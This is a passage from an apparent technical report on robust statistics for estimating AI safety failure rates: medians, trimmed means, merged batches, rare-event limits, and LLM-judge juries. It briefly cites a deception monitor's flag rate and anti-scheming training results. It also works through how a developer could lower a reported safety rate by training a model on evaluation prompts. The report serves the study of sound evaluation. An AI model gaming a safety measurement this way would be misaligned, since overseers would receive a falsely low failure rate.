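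They also study a version with two layers of faults, in which some batches are entirely bad and an adversary has altered a fraction α of the trials in each of the others. The remaining error is of order √α. Such alterations are a serious problem for general data, because a single altered value can move a batch mean any distance. They do less harm in yes-or-no trials. If a grader misjudges at most 1% of the trials in each sound batch, the recorded rate for each of those batches moves by at most one percentage point, and one can treat the misjudgements as heterogeneity with η of one percentage point.

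The first term in their formula contains √ε, whereas the median's shift contained ε. The difference comes from the weaker assumption about tails, which is the relevant one for rare events. Suppose the true rate is 0.02%. A batch of 500 then has 0.1 unsafe replies on average, so about one sound batch in ten records any. If up to 10% of batches may be contaminated, the same records could come from a model that never gives an unsafe reply, with contamination causing every positive result. The uncertainty is therefore as large as the rate itself, which is also the value of σ√(ε/m) for these numbers.

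### Batches of unequal size or reliability

The calculations so far assumed batches of equal size. If some batches are much smaller than others, an unweighted median can be inaccurate even on clean data. Suppose the evaluator adds 40 batches of ten trials to 20 sound batches of 500, all with a true rate of 4%. About 27 of the small batches record no unsafe replies, and the rest record rates of at least 10%. The median of all 60 batches falls to about 3.2%, although the small batches contain only 400 of the 10,400 trials.

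Weighting by size avoids that problem but gives a large contaminated batch more influence. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a compromise for estimating a single mean. If up to k batches might be contaminated, the algorithm first caps the weights of the 2k largest batches at the weight of the next largest. It then computes a confidence interval for each batch, finds the largest set of batches whose intervals all overlap one another, and averages their means using the capped weights. In the running example, the interval around 60% would overlap none of the others, so the algorithm would drop that batch. The 0% batch might stay if the intervals are wide enough.

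Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, ask how much batches of different sizes can contribute at all. They assume normally distributed observations with one shared mean, and sort the batches into groups whose sizes differ by less than a factor of two. If one sets aside the privacy requirements that are the paper's other subject, the squared error for one group, in units of σ², is about the larger of

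1/(number of trials in the group) and ε²/(trials per batch).

The best achievable error for the whole dataset is then that of the single best group, apart from logarithmic factors.

When 10% of batches may be contaminated, the formula gives a smaller error for 20 batches of 500 trials than for 10,000 batches of ten, although the second group has ten times as many trials. The error is about 0.01σ for the first group, or 0.2 percentage points at a 4% rate, and about 0.03σ for the second, or 0.6 points. Adding more ten-trial batches does not lower the second error, because the ε² term does not depend on the number of batches. An evaluator worried about bad batches would do better to use the 20 long ones and could ignore the rest. Without contamination, the second group would be more informative.

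These results describe orders of magnitude. The theorem requires sufficiently many batches in the best group, and 20 may be too few. It also does not cover batches that differ in both size and true rate, a case Ng and colleagues name as future work.

The best group depends on the contamination level ε, which an evaluator rarely knows. One solution is to try a series of values for ε, from high to low. Each value gives an estimate and an interval around it, and the intervals get narrower as ε falls. The procedure stops when the intervals no longer all share a point, and keeps the last estimate before that happened. Aliakbarpour and colleagues also describe a search over unknown contamination levels, which increases the data required by only a logarithmic factor.

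Sometimes an evaluator has a good idea of which data are less reliable. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, assume a known probability of corruption for each observation. For bounded data, such as yes-or-no trials, they show that it is enough to choose a threshold t, discard every observation whose corruption probability exceeds t, and take the plain average of the others. The best threshold minimises

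1/(number of observations kept) + t².

No other method improves on this by more than a constant factor.

Suppose human graders scored 2,000 trials and are wrong at most 1% of the time, while an automatic grader scored 8,000 and may be wrong 10% of the time. Keeping only the human-graded trials gives a value of 0.0006, and keeping everything gives 0.0101. After taking the square root and halving it for outcomes between 0 and 1, the errors are about 1.2 and 5 points, up to constants, so the evaluator should discard the automatically graded 80% of the data. The probabilities need only be roughly right, but the theorem assumes that faults occur independently across trials. If a grader breaks halfway through a batch, that assumption fails, and the evaluator must again treat the whole batch as the unit.

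### When the mean and the median answer different questions

All these theorems measure error against a common rate, and they are useful only when η is small. Suppose all 20 batches are sound, but 15 have a true rate of 2% and five have a true rate of 10%. The average rate is 4%, as in the running example, but the median of the batch means is about 2.3%. Adding more batches in the same proportions would leave the median there, and making the batches longer would move it closer to 2% and further from the mean.

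The trimmed mean here depends on the share of batches trimmed. A 10% trimmed mean removes two batches from each end and comes to about 3.5%, while a 25% trimmed mean removes all five batches with a 10% rate and comes to about 2.3%. For clean data with a common rate, the amount of trimming mainly affects the estimate's precision. Here it changes the estimand, so an evaluator who chose the share after seeing the results could report almost anything between 2.3% and 4%.

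Shuffling the trials across batches would bring the median back to about 4%, but it would remove the protection against faulty batches. Keeping batches whole limits the influence of a sound batch with a 10% rate just as it limits that of a faulty one.

The η in the theorems doesn't resolve this. It would have to be six points for a common rate of 4% to cover the batches at 10%, and a guarantee that allows a six-point error on a rate of 4% is no help. A more useful bound is the standard result that the mean and median of any list of numbers differ by at most one standard deviation. The true rates here have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and their mean and median differ by two points. An evaluator can make the same calculation with the observed batch means to see how much the choice between mean and median could matter.

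If the five high batches are sound, the average is 4%, but if a fault produced them, ε is 25% and the common rate is 2%. The batch means are the same in both cases. In general, when a fraction ε of the batches lies at a distance D from the others and could be either sound or broken, the two possible averages differ by εD. Jain and Orlitsky's variance test would detect an anomaly, since the batch means vary about 17 times as much as a common 4% rate would produce. But with a cut-off strict enough to be useful, the filter would then delete the five batches and return 2%, which would be right only if they were broken.

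Large differences between sound batches can also make the median less resistant to contaminated ones. Suppose nine sound batches have a rate of 2%, nine have a rate of 10%, and two are contaminated. The median is about 2.8% if both contaminated batches record 0%, and about 8.4% if both record 100%. In the running example, where the sound batches share a rate, the same change from 0% to 100% would move the median by only about a quarter of a point, because many sound batch means are close to the middle. With two separate clusters, almost none are. A plot of the 20 batch means would show the clusters, and a hierarchical model could estimate how widely the true rates vary.

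## Exact calculations for rare failures: when the median reads zero

A failure here is a trial in which the model does the unsafe thing. If failures are rare enough, most batches record none, so the median of the batch means is zero even though the model does fail. This problem comes from the steps between possible batch results, and it arises even if every batch is sound and all share one failure rate.

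A batch of m independent trials records no failure with probability (1 − p)^m. When

(1 − p)^m > 1/2,

a typical batch is empty, and with many batches the median is almost certain to be zero. Taking logarithms turns the condition into m < log 2/(−log(1 − p)). For small p the denominator is close to p, so the condition is roughly mp < 0.69. A batch therefore has to be long enough to expect about 0.7 failures before the median can register any.

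| True rate p | Smallest batch for which the typical result is not zero |
|---|---|
| 4% | 17 trials |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.17% | 408 |
| 0.1% | 693 |
| 0.025% | 2,773 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 |
| 0.001% | 69,315 |

The figures in this table and in the worked example below come from direct calculations with the binomial distribution, not from a published study.

The earlier 4% example, with batches of 500 trials, was far from the threshold, but real evaluations do report rates in the table's lower rows. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's o1 system card, in which a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of replies to 100,000 synthetic prompts. Splitting those replies into 500 batches of 200 would have given a median of zero, while 200 batches of 500 would have given 0.2%.

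A zero median can also hide differences between models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates that three language models fail on 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061% of school mathematics problems from one template. In batches of 1,000 trials, all three would have a median of zero, although the worst model fails about 2.4 times as often as the best.

The median can still be inaccurate just past the threshold. At p = 0.1%, lengthening the batches from 692 to 693 trials moves the median from zero failures to one, which is a rate of 0.144%, or 44% too high. Nowakowski (2020), in *Uniqueness of a Median of a Binomial Distribution with Rational Probability*, proves that the binomial median is unique for every rate that is a ratio of whole numbers, except a rate of exactly one half with an odd number of trials. The median is therefore a single whole number of failures and cannot take a value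 between zero and one. A bound due to Hamza puts the median within log 2, or about 0.69, of the expected number of failures, mp. With this bound, a batch needs about seven expected failures to guarantee that the median is within 10% of the true rate.

### One hundred sound batches

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 batches of 500 trials, all sound, on a model with a true failure rate of 0.1%. The expected total is 50 failures in 50,000 trials. The chance that a batch records no failures is 0.999^500, or 60.6%. On average, about 61 batches record none, 30 record one, eight record two, and one or two record at least three.

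The pooled mean estimates the 0.1% failure rate well, with a standard error of 0.014 percentage points. The median of the batch means is exactly zero in about 98% of such evaluations, and adding more batches of the same length only makes a median of zero more likely.

An estimate of zero has an absolute error of only a tenth of a percentage point, which makes it look very accurate compared with the earlier examples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that the measure of error should reflect the consequences of the errors. An underestimate can leave a real failure mode undetected, while an overestimate can cause false alarms or misdirect auditing effort. The paper proposes a measure that lets users weight the two differently and stays finite when the estimate is zero.

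Trimming also lowers the estimate, but by less than taking the median does. A 10% trimmed mean removes ten batches from each end. The bottom ten contain no failures, while the top ten contain, on average, about 21 of the 50. The remaining 80 batches have about 29 failures in 40,000 trials, which gives an estimate of 0.073%, about 27% too low.

Heavier trimming increases the bias. Removing 25% of batches from each end gives an estimate of about 0.057%, and removing 40% usually gives zero, because only about 39 batches contain any failures. Adding more batches of the same size would not help, since the bias depends on the expected number of failures per batch and the share trimmed.

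### Merging batches

The simplest fix is to merge batches until the expected number of failures in each block is at least several. Merging the 100 batches in groups of ten gives ten blocks of 5,000 trials, with five expected failures in each. The median of the ten block means averages about 0.097%, with a random error of roughly 0.017 percentage points.

The table shows the effect of different amounts of merging. The fourth column gives the range of true rates that would produce the same typical result, and the last gives the number of bad batches the median can tolerate if each one lands in a different block.

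| Blocks | Expected failures per block | Typical block result | True rates with the same typical result | Bad batches survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% to 0.139% | 49 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.069% to 0.168% | 24 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.08% | 0.067% to 0.107% | 9 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.093% to 0.113% | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.097% to 0.107% | 2 |

Fifty blocks appear to give the right answer partly by luck, because their median would usually be 0.1% for almost any true rate between 0.07% and 0.17%. With ten blocks, the median follows the true rate much more closely.

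The last column applies the earlier rule that the number of blocks must exceed twice the number of bad batches. If four batches record 100% and fall into four of the ten blocks, the median still averages about 0.14%, while the pooled mean is 4.1%. If a fifth bad batch falls into a fifth block, the median rises to about 5%.

That rule assumes the worst about how the bad batches are spread across blocks. If faults tend to follow a machine or a version of the grader, the evaluator can put batches that shared a machine or version in the same block, so that a single cause spoils fewer blocks. The evaluator has to fix the grouping before anyone sees the results, because different groupings of the same batches can give different medians.

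### How many blocks the data can support

Lugosi and Mendelson's survey includes a theorem, due to Minsker and Strawn, that helps to choose the number of blocks. It uses the third moment ρ, the average cubed distance of an observation from the mean, which is large for lopsided data. With K now counting blocks, the theorem bounds the error of median-of-means by a constant times

σ√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) + ρK/(2σ²n).

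The first term is ordinary random error. The second accounts for the gap between the median and the mean of a skewed distribution, and it grows with the number of blocks, K. Lugosi and Mendelson note that K ≤ (2σ³/ρ)√n is enough to keep the second term from dominating.

For yes-or-no trials, σ² is p(1 − p) and ρ is p(1 − p)[(1 − p)² + p²]. When p is small, both are close to p, so σ³/ρ is close to √p and the limit becomes

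K ≤ 2√(np), approximately.

The number of blocks should be at most about twice the square root of np, the expected total number of failures. With 50 expected failures, the limit is about 14 blocks.

The factor √p is easy to overlook. In *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation*, Minsker and Strawn simulate a skewed distribution with a mean of 0.33 and a median of 0.19. The error of median-of-means stays mostly flat up to about √n batches, after which bias becomes visible. An evaluator who took √n as a general rule would allow up to 224 batches for 50,000 trials and conclude that 100 are safe, but at a failure rate of 0.1%, the median of those 100 batches would be zero.

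Fourteen blocks is a guide and carries no guarantee in this example, because the theorem has a further condition:

√(log(2/δ)/(2K)) + ρ/(2σ³√m) ≤ 1/4,

where m is the number of trials in a block. For rare failures the second term is about 1/(2√(mp)), so each block must expect more than four failures even if the number of blocks is unlimited. At 95% confidence, the cheapest way to meet the condition is with about 118 blocks that expect 16 failures each. That is nearly 1,900 failures in total, or 1.9 million trials at a rate of 0.1%. The exact calculation for ten blocks shows that the median can work with far less data than the theorem requires.

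The guide also implies that the median can tolerate fewer bad batches when failures are rarer. The number of blocks must be more than twice the number of bad batches but at most 2√(np), so the number of bad batches must be below √(np), the square root of the expected number of real failures. For 50,000 trials, the guide allows about 44 blocks and 21 bad batches at a failure rate of 1%, 14 blocks and six bad batches at 0.1%, and four blocks and one bad batch at 0.01%.

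Longer batches ease this limit, but extra batches of the same length do not. A block needs λ/(mp) batches of m trials to have λ expected failures, and the median is then safe only while the contaminated fraction ε is below mp/(2λ). In the example, with five expected failures per block, ε must stay below 5% however many batches there are. Tolerating 10% would require batches of more than 1,000 trials.

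Another way to get more failures per batch is to make the model fail more often. Reichherzer and colleagues do this for models whose developers have fine-tuned them to suppress a failure. They compare the model's word probabilities before and after the fine-tuning, then shift these probabilities in the opposite direction until the failure becomes common. In one example, the altered model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, about 12%. They then extrapolate to the original model's failure rate. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates they measured directly.

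At a 12% failure rate, a batch of six trials usually contains a failure, so an evaluator could apply a median or a trimmed mean to the altered model without merging many batches. However, the method needs the full word probabilities of both versions of the model. Any error in the extrapolation also affects every batch equally, so a median across batches cannot reduce it.

### One-sided trimming and bias corrections

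Removing empty batches does not protect against high ones, so an evaluator might trim only the top. On clean data this increases the bias. If the evaluator removes the top ten batches and keeps the empty ones, the estimate falls from 0.073% to 0.065%. One-sided trimming makes sense only if faults can raise the recorded rate but not lower it, and if the evaluator knows roughly how many batches are faulty.

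The table compares the methods when some of the 100 batches are bad. The last column uses a correction explained below.

| Batches | Pooled mean | 10% trimmed from each end | 10% trimmed from the top | Estimate from the share of empty batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sound | 0.10% | 0.073% | 0.065% | 0.10% |
| Ten record 0% | 0.09% | 0.064% | 0.057% | 0.087% |
| Ten record 100% | 10.1% | 0.113% | 0.10% | 0.121% |
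| Eleven record 100% | 11.1% | 1.36% | 1.21% | 0.123% |

Top trimming gives exactly the right estimate when it removes ten bad batches and nothing else. Leaving in one bad batch makes the estimate about 12 times too high, while removing ten sound batches makes it about a third too low. Trimming too much is therefore better than trimming too little for someone who worries more about broken graders than about an underestimate.

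The last column instead estimates p from the fraction f of batches that are empty, which is possible even though the median is zero. Setting (1 − p)^m = f gives p = 1 − f^(1/m). Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how common an infection is from pooled samples. One bad batch can change f by at most 1/K, whatever rate it records.

On clean data this estimate has a standard error of about 0.016 percentage points, close to the pooled mean's 0.014. In this example it is also more precise than the median of ten merged blocks and tolerates more bad batches. However, it assumes that the sound batches all have the same failure rate. If half of them had a rate of zero and the other half a rate of 0.2%, the average would still be 0.1%, but the estimate would be about 0.076%.

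An evaluator can also correct the median of merged blocks for skewness, the source of the 1/m bias that de Juan and Mazuelas describe. For rare failures, this bias lowers the median by about a sixth of a failure per block. Adding 1/(6m) to the median of the ten blocks raises its average from 0.097% to about 0.100%. The correction works only when blocks contain several failures on average. Applied to the unmerged batches, it would raise a median of zero to only 0.033%, a third of the true rate.

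Orenstein (2019), in *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means*, uses skewness for the opposite purpose, to pull a plain mean part of the way towards a median. His method draws many sets of random weights, computes a weighted mean with each and takes the median of the results. He derives an approximation that needs no random draws:

mean − (1/3) × (standard deviation × skewness)/(Nα + 2),

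where N is the number of values being combined and α sets the position between median and mean. He recommends α = 1 as a compromise. The aim is to accept a little bias in return for less variance when the data are very skewed.

For the 100 sound batch means in the example, the adjustment changes the estimate by less than a hundredth of its value. If one batch mean is 100%, the pooled mean is 1.10% and the adjusted value is about 0.78%, nearly eight times the true rate. So this correction can stabilize an estimate from sound but skewed data, but it gives little protection against a broken grader.

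### Limits when no failures appear

If an evaluation records no failures in n trials, the true failure rate may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate p at which n trials would have a 5% chance of showing no failures. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and is close to 3/n. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of OpenAI's o4-mini after anti-scheming training. The upper limit there is 0.107%, so a rate of one in a thousand remains possible.

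The constant depends on the confidence level. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* gives an upper limit of 0.00053% for no failures in a million trials. This is 5.3/n, the upper end of a two-sided 99% interval.

The 3/n limit applies only when there are no failures anywhere in the data, so a median of zero does not justify using it. In the example, it would give an upper limit of 3/50,000, or 0.006%, even though the evaluation recorded about 50 failures and the true rate was 0.1%.

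A zero median does support a weaker upper limit on p. It means that at least 51 of the 100 batches were empty, which would have less than a 5% chance of happening if p were above about 0.17%. If up to ten of the empty batches may have timed out, we can only assume that 41 of the 90 sound batches were empty, and the limit rises to about 0.20%. Both calculations assume independent trials and a shared failure rate, so they don't cover a case where all the failures came from one sound but atypical batch.

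## Experiments with deliberately corrupted inputs

In these experiments, researchers know the right answer, corrupt some of the data and measure each method's error. This can show how a method performs when its guarantee is too loose to be useful, as with the 50-point bound for Jain and Orlitsky's filter. The experiments below deal with simulated word frequencies, quality scores, updates to a shared model, benchmark rankings and function values. None estimates a safety rate, so an evaluator has to work out how each result applies to safety evaluations.

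### Bad batches at the most damaging distance

Jain and Orlitsky tested their filter, which deletes batches far from the median and pools the rest, on simulated data. They compared it with a naive average of all the data and with an "oracle" that pools only the batches known to be good. For each setting, they averaged the error over ten runs.

Most of the simulations had 40% bad batches. With batches of 1,000 trials, the filter nearly matched the oracle and had a far smaller error than the naive average. In one series, Jain and Orlitsky kept 80,000 good batches and added bad ones until these made up 49%. The filter's error grew roughly in proportion to the share of bad batches, but the estimate was still accurate at 49%. In another series, they added batches while keeping the share of bad ones at 40%. The oracle's error kept falling, while the filter's levelled off, as expected from the theoretical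 limit.

Jain and Orlitsky also tried many kinds of bad batches and found that their distance from the truth mattered most. The filter easily deletes batches that are far away, and batches that are very close do little harm. The most harmful distance lies in between and depends on the settings, so they searched for it each time and reported the filter's worst result.

A filter's error peaks when the corrupted batches have an intermediate rate, unlike the error of the pooled mean or the median. An experiment that injects only batches at 100% therefore makes a filter look better than it is. For example, a grader that wrongly flags one safe reply in 40 would give a batch rate of about 6.4%, just inside a cut-off of three standard deviations, so the filter would keep the batch.

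Conditions in these simulations were much more favourable than in a typical safety evaluation. The simulations used tens of thousands of batches, and the algorithm takes the share of contaminated batches as an input. Jain and Orlitsky report no simulation in which the uncontaminated batches differed from one another.

### Panels of language-model judges

The experiment closest to AI safety evaluation concerns juries, in which several language models score the same reply and the evaluator averages their scores. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaced the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. If each judge rates a reply on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, the geometric median treats each judge's ratings as one point, whereas a coordinate-wise median takes the middle rating for each attribute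 separately.

The researchers used three datasets and 13 judges with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters. HelpSteer 2 supplied 1,000 replies that people had rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and UltraFeedback supplied 1,000 that GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes. HelpSteer 3 contains human preferences between pairs of replies, which the researchers converted to a single number from −4 to 4. They describe 2,017 such comparisons in one place and an evaluation on 100 of them in another.

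Acharya and colleagues formed four juries of three judges each. They replaced individual judges' scores at random, at rates from 0% to 50%, and measured the root-mean-square error against the reference ratings.

| Corruption | What replaces a judge's scores | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Zero on every attribute, as when software cannot read the judge's answer | Errors within 0.3 of each other |
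| Inverted | The reference score mirrored on the scale, so that 3 out of 4 becomes 1 | Errors within 0.3 of each other |
| Random extremes | The lowest or highest score, chosen at random for each attribute | Error about 19% lower for one jury at 30% corruption |
| Far outliers | The reference score plus 10, plus noise without any limit | Error 10 to 1,000 times lower |

The geometric median's largest gains over the mean came with far outliers. At 40% corruption on HelpSteer 2, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's was about 9.2. Both estimates are useless on a scale from 0 to 4, and a simple check for scores outside the scale would have caught nearly all of these outliers. The paper's theorem that the mean can have unlimited bias also depends on scores outside the scale. If every bad score lies between 0 and 4, 30% corruption can shift the mean by at most 1.2 points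 on average. These gains do not carry over to safety rates, because a batch rate always lies between 0% and 100%.

When the corrupted scores were random extremes, a jury of three small models had an error of 1.18 using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the mean. Mistral Large 3, a single judge 18 times the jury's combined size, had an error of 1.55, but 30% of its scores were also corrupted and there were no other judges to offset them. Acharya and colleagues call the comparison between the median and the mean within the same jury the fair one.

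The geometric median also beat the coordinate-wise median on random extremes, because it can detect an implausible combination of ratings. That advantage disappears when each judge gives only one number, because both methods then reduce to the ordinary median.

### Where the mean did as well or better

Zeros and inverted scores are the corruptions most like faults in a rate, because they stay on the scale. Acharya and colleagues attribute the small gap for these corruptions to cases that happen to leave the mean unchanged. That cannot fully explain the result for zeros, because replacing 30% of the scores with zeros for a reply that deserves a 3 lowers the mean by 0.9 on average.

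The size of the jury is another possible explanation. The median of three scores fails when two or more are bad, which happens 21.6% of the time at 30% corruption. Suppose the reply deserves a 3, the sound judges all give it a 3, and the bad scores are zeros. Each bad score then lowers the mean by one point, and the mean's root-mean-square error is 1.2. The median is usually exact but is off by three points when it fails, so its root-mean-square error is 1.39. In this simplified case, the mean has the smaller error when the corruption rate exceeds one in six, regardless of how far the bad scores are from 3.

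The comparison changes for a safety rate, which averages over many replies, because random errors largely cancel and only the bias remains. In the same example, the mean is too low by 0.9 points on average and the median by 0.65. The median has the smaller bias at every corruption rate below 50%.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the median of three judges is a majority vote. Suppose 4% of replies are unsafe and 10% of verdicts, chosen at random, are replaced with "unsafe". If the remaining verdicts are correct, averaging the verdicts gives an unsafe rate of 13.6%, and the majority vote gives 6.7%. The majority vote removes most of the error, but its estimate is still two-thirds too high.

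The mean also did slightly better when the injected errors were harmless. Acharya and colleagues replaced some judges' scores with the reference score plus random noise (standard deviation 0.8), keeping the results within the scale. All the methods became more accurate as the number of replaced scores increased, presumably because the noisy scores were closer to the reference than the judges' own. Without injected corruption, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% larger than the mean's, with a typical difference of 0.9%.

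The experiment provides little evidence about the other two methods in this report. The trimmed mean appears only in a synthetic simulation, where it did badly, but the researchers removed only half as many points as the contamination required. With three single-number scores, removing the highest and lowest would leave the median. Median-of-means would add nothing in such a small jury either, because blocks of one judge give the ordinary median and larger blocks leave too few blocks to compare. Acharya and colleagues leave to future work a wider comparison that includes median-of-means.

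### Judges that make the same mistakes

A jury helps less if its members err together. For N equally reliable judges whose errors have correlation γ, the mean is only as precise as the mean of

N/(1 + (N − 1)γ)

independent judges. However many judges one adds, this number never exceeds 1/γ.

Acharya and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.49 on both HelpSteer datasets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. At 0.49, three judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and an unlimited number to about two. This fits their finding that accuracy improved up to three judges and barely changed with a fourth.

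However, those figures are correlations between scores, and the formula requires correlations between errors. Two excellent judges would give highly correlated scores because both recognize good replies. A second measure partly avoids this problem by recording whether each judge came within a set distance of the reference. Its correlations were between 0.45 and 0.53, which again makes three judges equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the paper's guarantee for correlated juries gives no useful probability at that size.

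Batches that share a grader or a machine can be correlated in the same way, and a median cannot correct an error that all of them share. With 20 batches and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the formula gives the equivalent of about seven independent batches.

### Honest sources that disagree

In distributed machine learning, many computers, called workers, compute updates to a shared model, and a central server combines them. Some workers may be faulty or controlled by an attacker, and the others may send different updates because they hold different data. Combining the updates is therefore the same problem as aggregating evaluation batches when some are contaminated and others are atypical.

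In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) observed that most defences assumed all workers had identical data. They designed attacks that exploited differences between workers and greatly reduced performance. Their remedy, bucketing, puts the workers' proposals into small random groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. If that rule is a median, bucketing is median-of-means with several batches merged into each block.

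*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) identifies two weaknesses of bucketing. It can multiply the contaminated share by the group size, as merging batches can. It is also not guaranteed to reduce the differences between honest inputs, even when no input is corrupt, because the shuffle may group similar inputs together.

The earlier example of 15 batches at 2% and five at 10%, which average 4%, shows the second weakness. If an evaluator shuffles the batches into ten pairs and takes the median of the pair means, the result depends heavily on the shuffle, even though every batch is sound. The five high batches land in five different pairs 52% of the time, and the median is then usually close to 4%. Otherwise at least two of them share a pair, and the median is usually between 2% and 2.5%.

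*Fixing by Mixing* instead replaces each input with the average of itself and its nearest neighbours. In experiments, this estimated the honest average with consistently smaller errors than bucketing did. It also blends unusual inputs into the majority. With 20 batches and an allowance for two bad ones, the method averages each batch with its 17 nearest neighbours. If one language were at 40% and the other 19 at 4%, the 40% would become 6% before the robust rule was applied.

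### Why a robust rule can ignore honest minorities

A definition by Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, helps explain why this happens. They assume that up to f of the K inputs are bad and measure a rule's error by the ratio

(distance from the honest average)² / (variance among the honest inputs).

A rule's robustness coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all inputs and all choices of which K − f are honest. A smaller coefficient is better, and a rule is robust if its coefficient is finite.

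Suppose 18 languages have a measured rate of exactly 4% and two have a rate of 40%, with f set to two. Under the definition, the 18 matching languages could be the honest ones. Their variance is zero, so any answer other than 4% would make the ratio infinite. Every robust rule must therefore return exactly 4%, even if all 20 batches are sound and the average is 7.6%. Bareilles and colleagues consider this case of little interest because any reasonable rule should return the value on which K − f inputs agree. A safety evaluator, however, may care most about the two languages with a 40% rate.

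Bad inputs can distort a result without looking unusual. Bareilles and colleagues analyse Krum, a rule that selects the single input closest to its neighbours. One of their constructions, translated into rates, has nine sound batches at 2%, nine sound batches at 10% and two contaminated batches at 2%. Krum returns 2%, although the sound batches average 6%. As in the earlier example with two clusters, the contaminated batches only give one cluster a majority, and the median would also be 2% apart from chance variation.

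Another construction makes MultiKrum discard sound inputs and keep contaminated ones. MultiKrum averages several of the inputs closest to their neighbours. Suppose 16 sound batches have a rate of 10%, two sound batches have 2%, and two contaminated batches are just below 18%. If MultiKrum keeps 18 batches, it drops the two at 2% because they are slightly further from the rest than the contaminated ones. It returns 10.9%, while the sound batches average 9.1%.

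No rule can avoid this kind of error entirely. Bareilles and colleagues give a lower limit of f/(K − 2f) on the coefficient when f of K batches are bad. With two bad batches out of 20, the limit is 0.125. Its square root is about 0.35, so no rule can guarantee an error below about 35% of the standard deviation among the honest batches. If the honest batches' rates have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the best possible guarantee is about 1.2 points.

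### Rigging a leaderboard with the mean or the median

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer must train a model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard. They used scores for 22 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and for 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged.

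The table shows the number of tasks needed for the typical model. *Pairwise majority* requires the model to match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks. *Mean win rate* ranks models by the share of models they match or beat, averaged across tasks.

| Ranking rule | MMLU, out of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
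| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The median was harder to rig than the mean on MMLU but slightly easier on BIG-Bench Hard. To win under the median, a model needs to reach the best rival's median on only about half of the tasks, which is at most 12 on BIG-Bench Hard. Under the mean, a large enough gain on one task would be enough if scores had no upper limit, but they cannot exceed 100%. For example, if a model averages 40% on 24 tasks and the leader averages 70%, the developer has to gain 720 points in total. Raising a task to 100% gains about 60 points, so this also takes about 12 tasks.

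For models already near the top, the mean and median differed little. On MMLU, training on at most five tasks was enough for 14% of models under the mean and 9% under the median, with wide uncertainty because there were few developers. On BIG-Bench Hard, it was enough for 0.98% under the mean and 1.04% under the median. Mean win rate was the hardest rule to rig for the typical model, but it only compares models and cannot be used to estimate how often a model behaves unsafely.

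Gordienko and colleagues note that their assumptions favour the developer, since real training on leaked test data may help only partly and may harm performance elsewhere. A developer could do the equivalent for a safety rate by training a model on the prompts in some batches until it never complies with them. Suppose the rate is 4% in each of 20 batches of 500 trials. If the developer brings five batches to zero, the pooled mean falls to 3.0% and the median to about 3.6%. With ten batches at zero, the pooled mean is 2.0% and the median about 1.3%. With 11, the pooled mean is still 1.8%, but the median is zero.

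### Four ways to combine failed evaluations

The most direct comparison of the mean, median, trimmed mean and median-of-means comes from numerical optimization. In *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization*, Liu and Roberts (2026) studied software that searches for the lowest value of a function by evaluating it repeatedly at different points. In their failure test, each evaluation returned the exact value with probability 80% and −10,000 otherwise. They ran each method ten times on each of 53 small problems and 29 larger ones.

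With 30 evaluations per point, the median solved almost all of the small problems and about 95% of the larger ones. The other three methods solved few of the small problems and 10% to 15% of the larger ones.

The binomial distribution explains the difference. On average, six of the 30 evaluations fail. The median is wrong only if at least 15 fail, which happens about once in 4,300 attempts. The trimmed mean removes three values from each end, so it is exact only when no more than three evaluations fail, which happens 12% of the time. The median-of-means uses five blocks of six and is exact only when at least three blocks contain no failures, also about 12% of the time. Both results are specific to this setup. Trimming more than 20% from each end would have worked much better, and median-of-means did badly because the failures were scattered across its blocks.

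The number of evaluations per point also mattered. In a second version of the test, the software used few early in the search and more later. The median lost much of its advantage on the small problems. On the larger ones, every method solved only about 10% to 20%, and the trimmed mean did best. At this failure rate, a median of three evaluations is wrong about 10% of the time, and early mistakes can misdirect the search.

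Liu and Roberts found almost no difference between the methods when the errors were normally distributed. With extremely heavy-tailed errors, the plain mean solved about 40% of the larger problems at 30 evaluations per point, and the robust methods did substantially better. This advantage depends on unbounded values, as it did with the far outliers in the jury experiment.

Their failure test also gave the median an unusual advantage, because all the successful evaluations at a point agreed exactly, whereas batch means vary by chance even when every batch is sound.

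The goal was different too. An optimizer can still find the lowest point if failures shift its estimates by the same amount everywhere, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model complies with 4% or 7% of harmful requests would get the wrong rate. The shift matters less when comparing two models run in the same faulty batches, provided the faults affected both equally.

### What a test on safety rates would need

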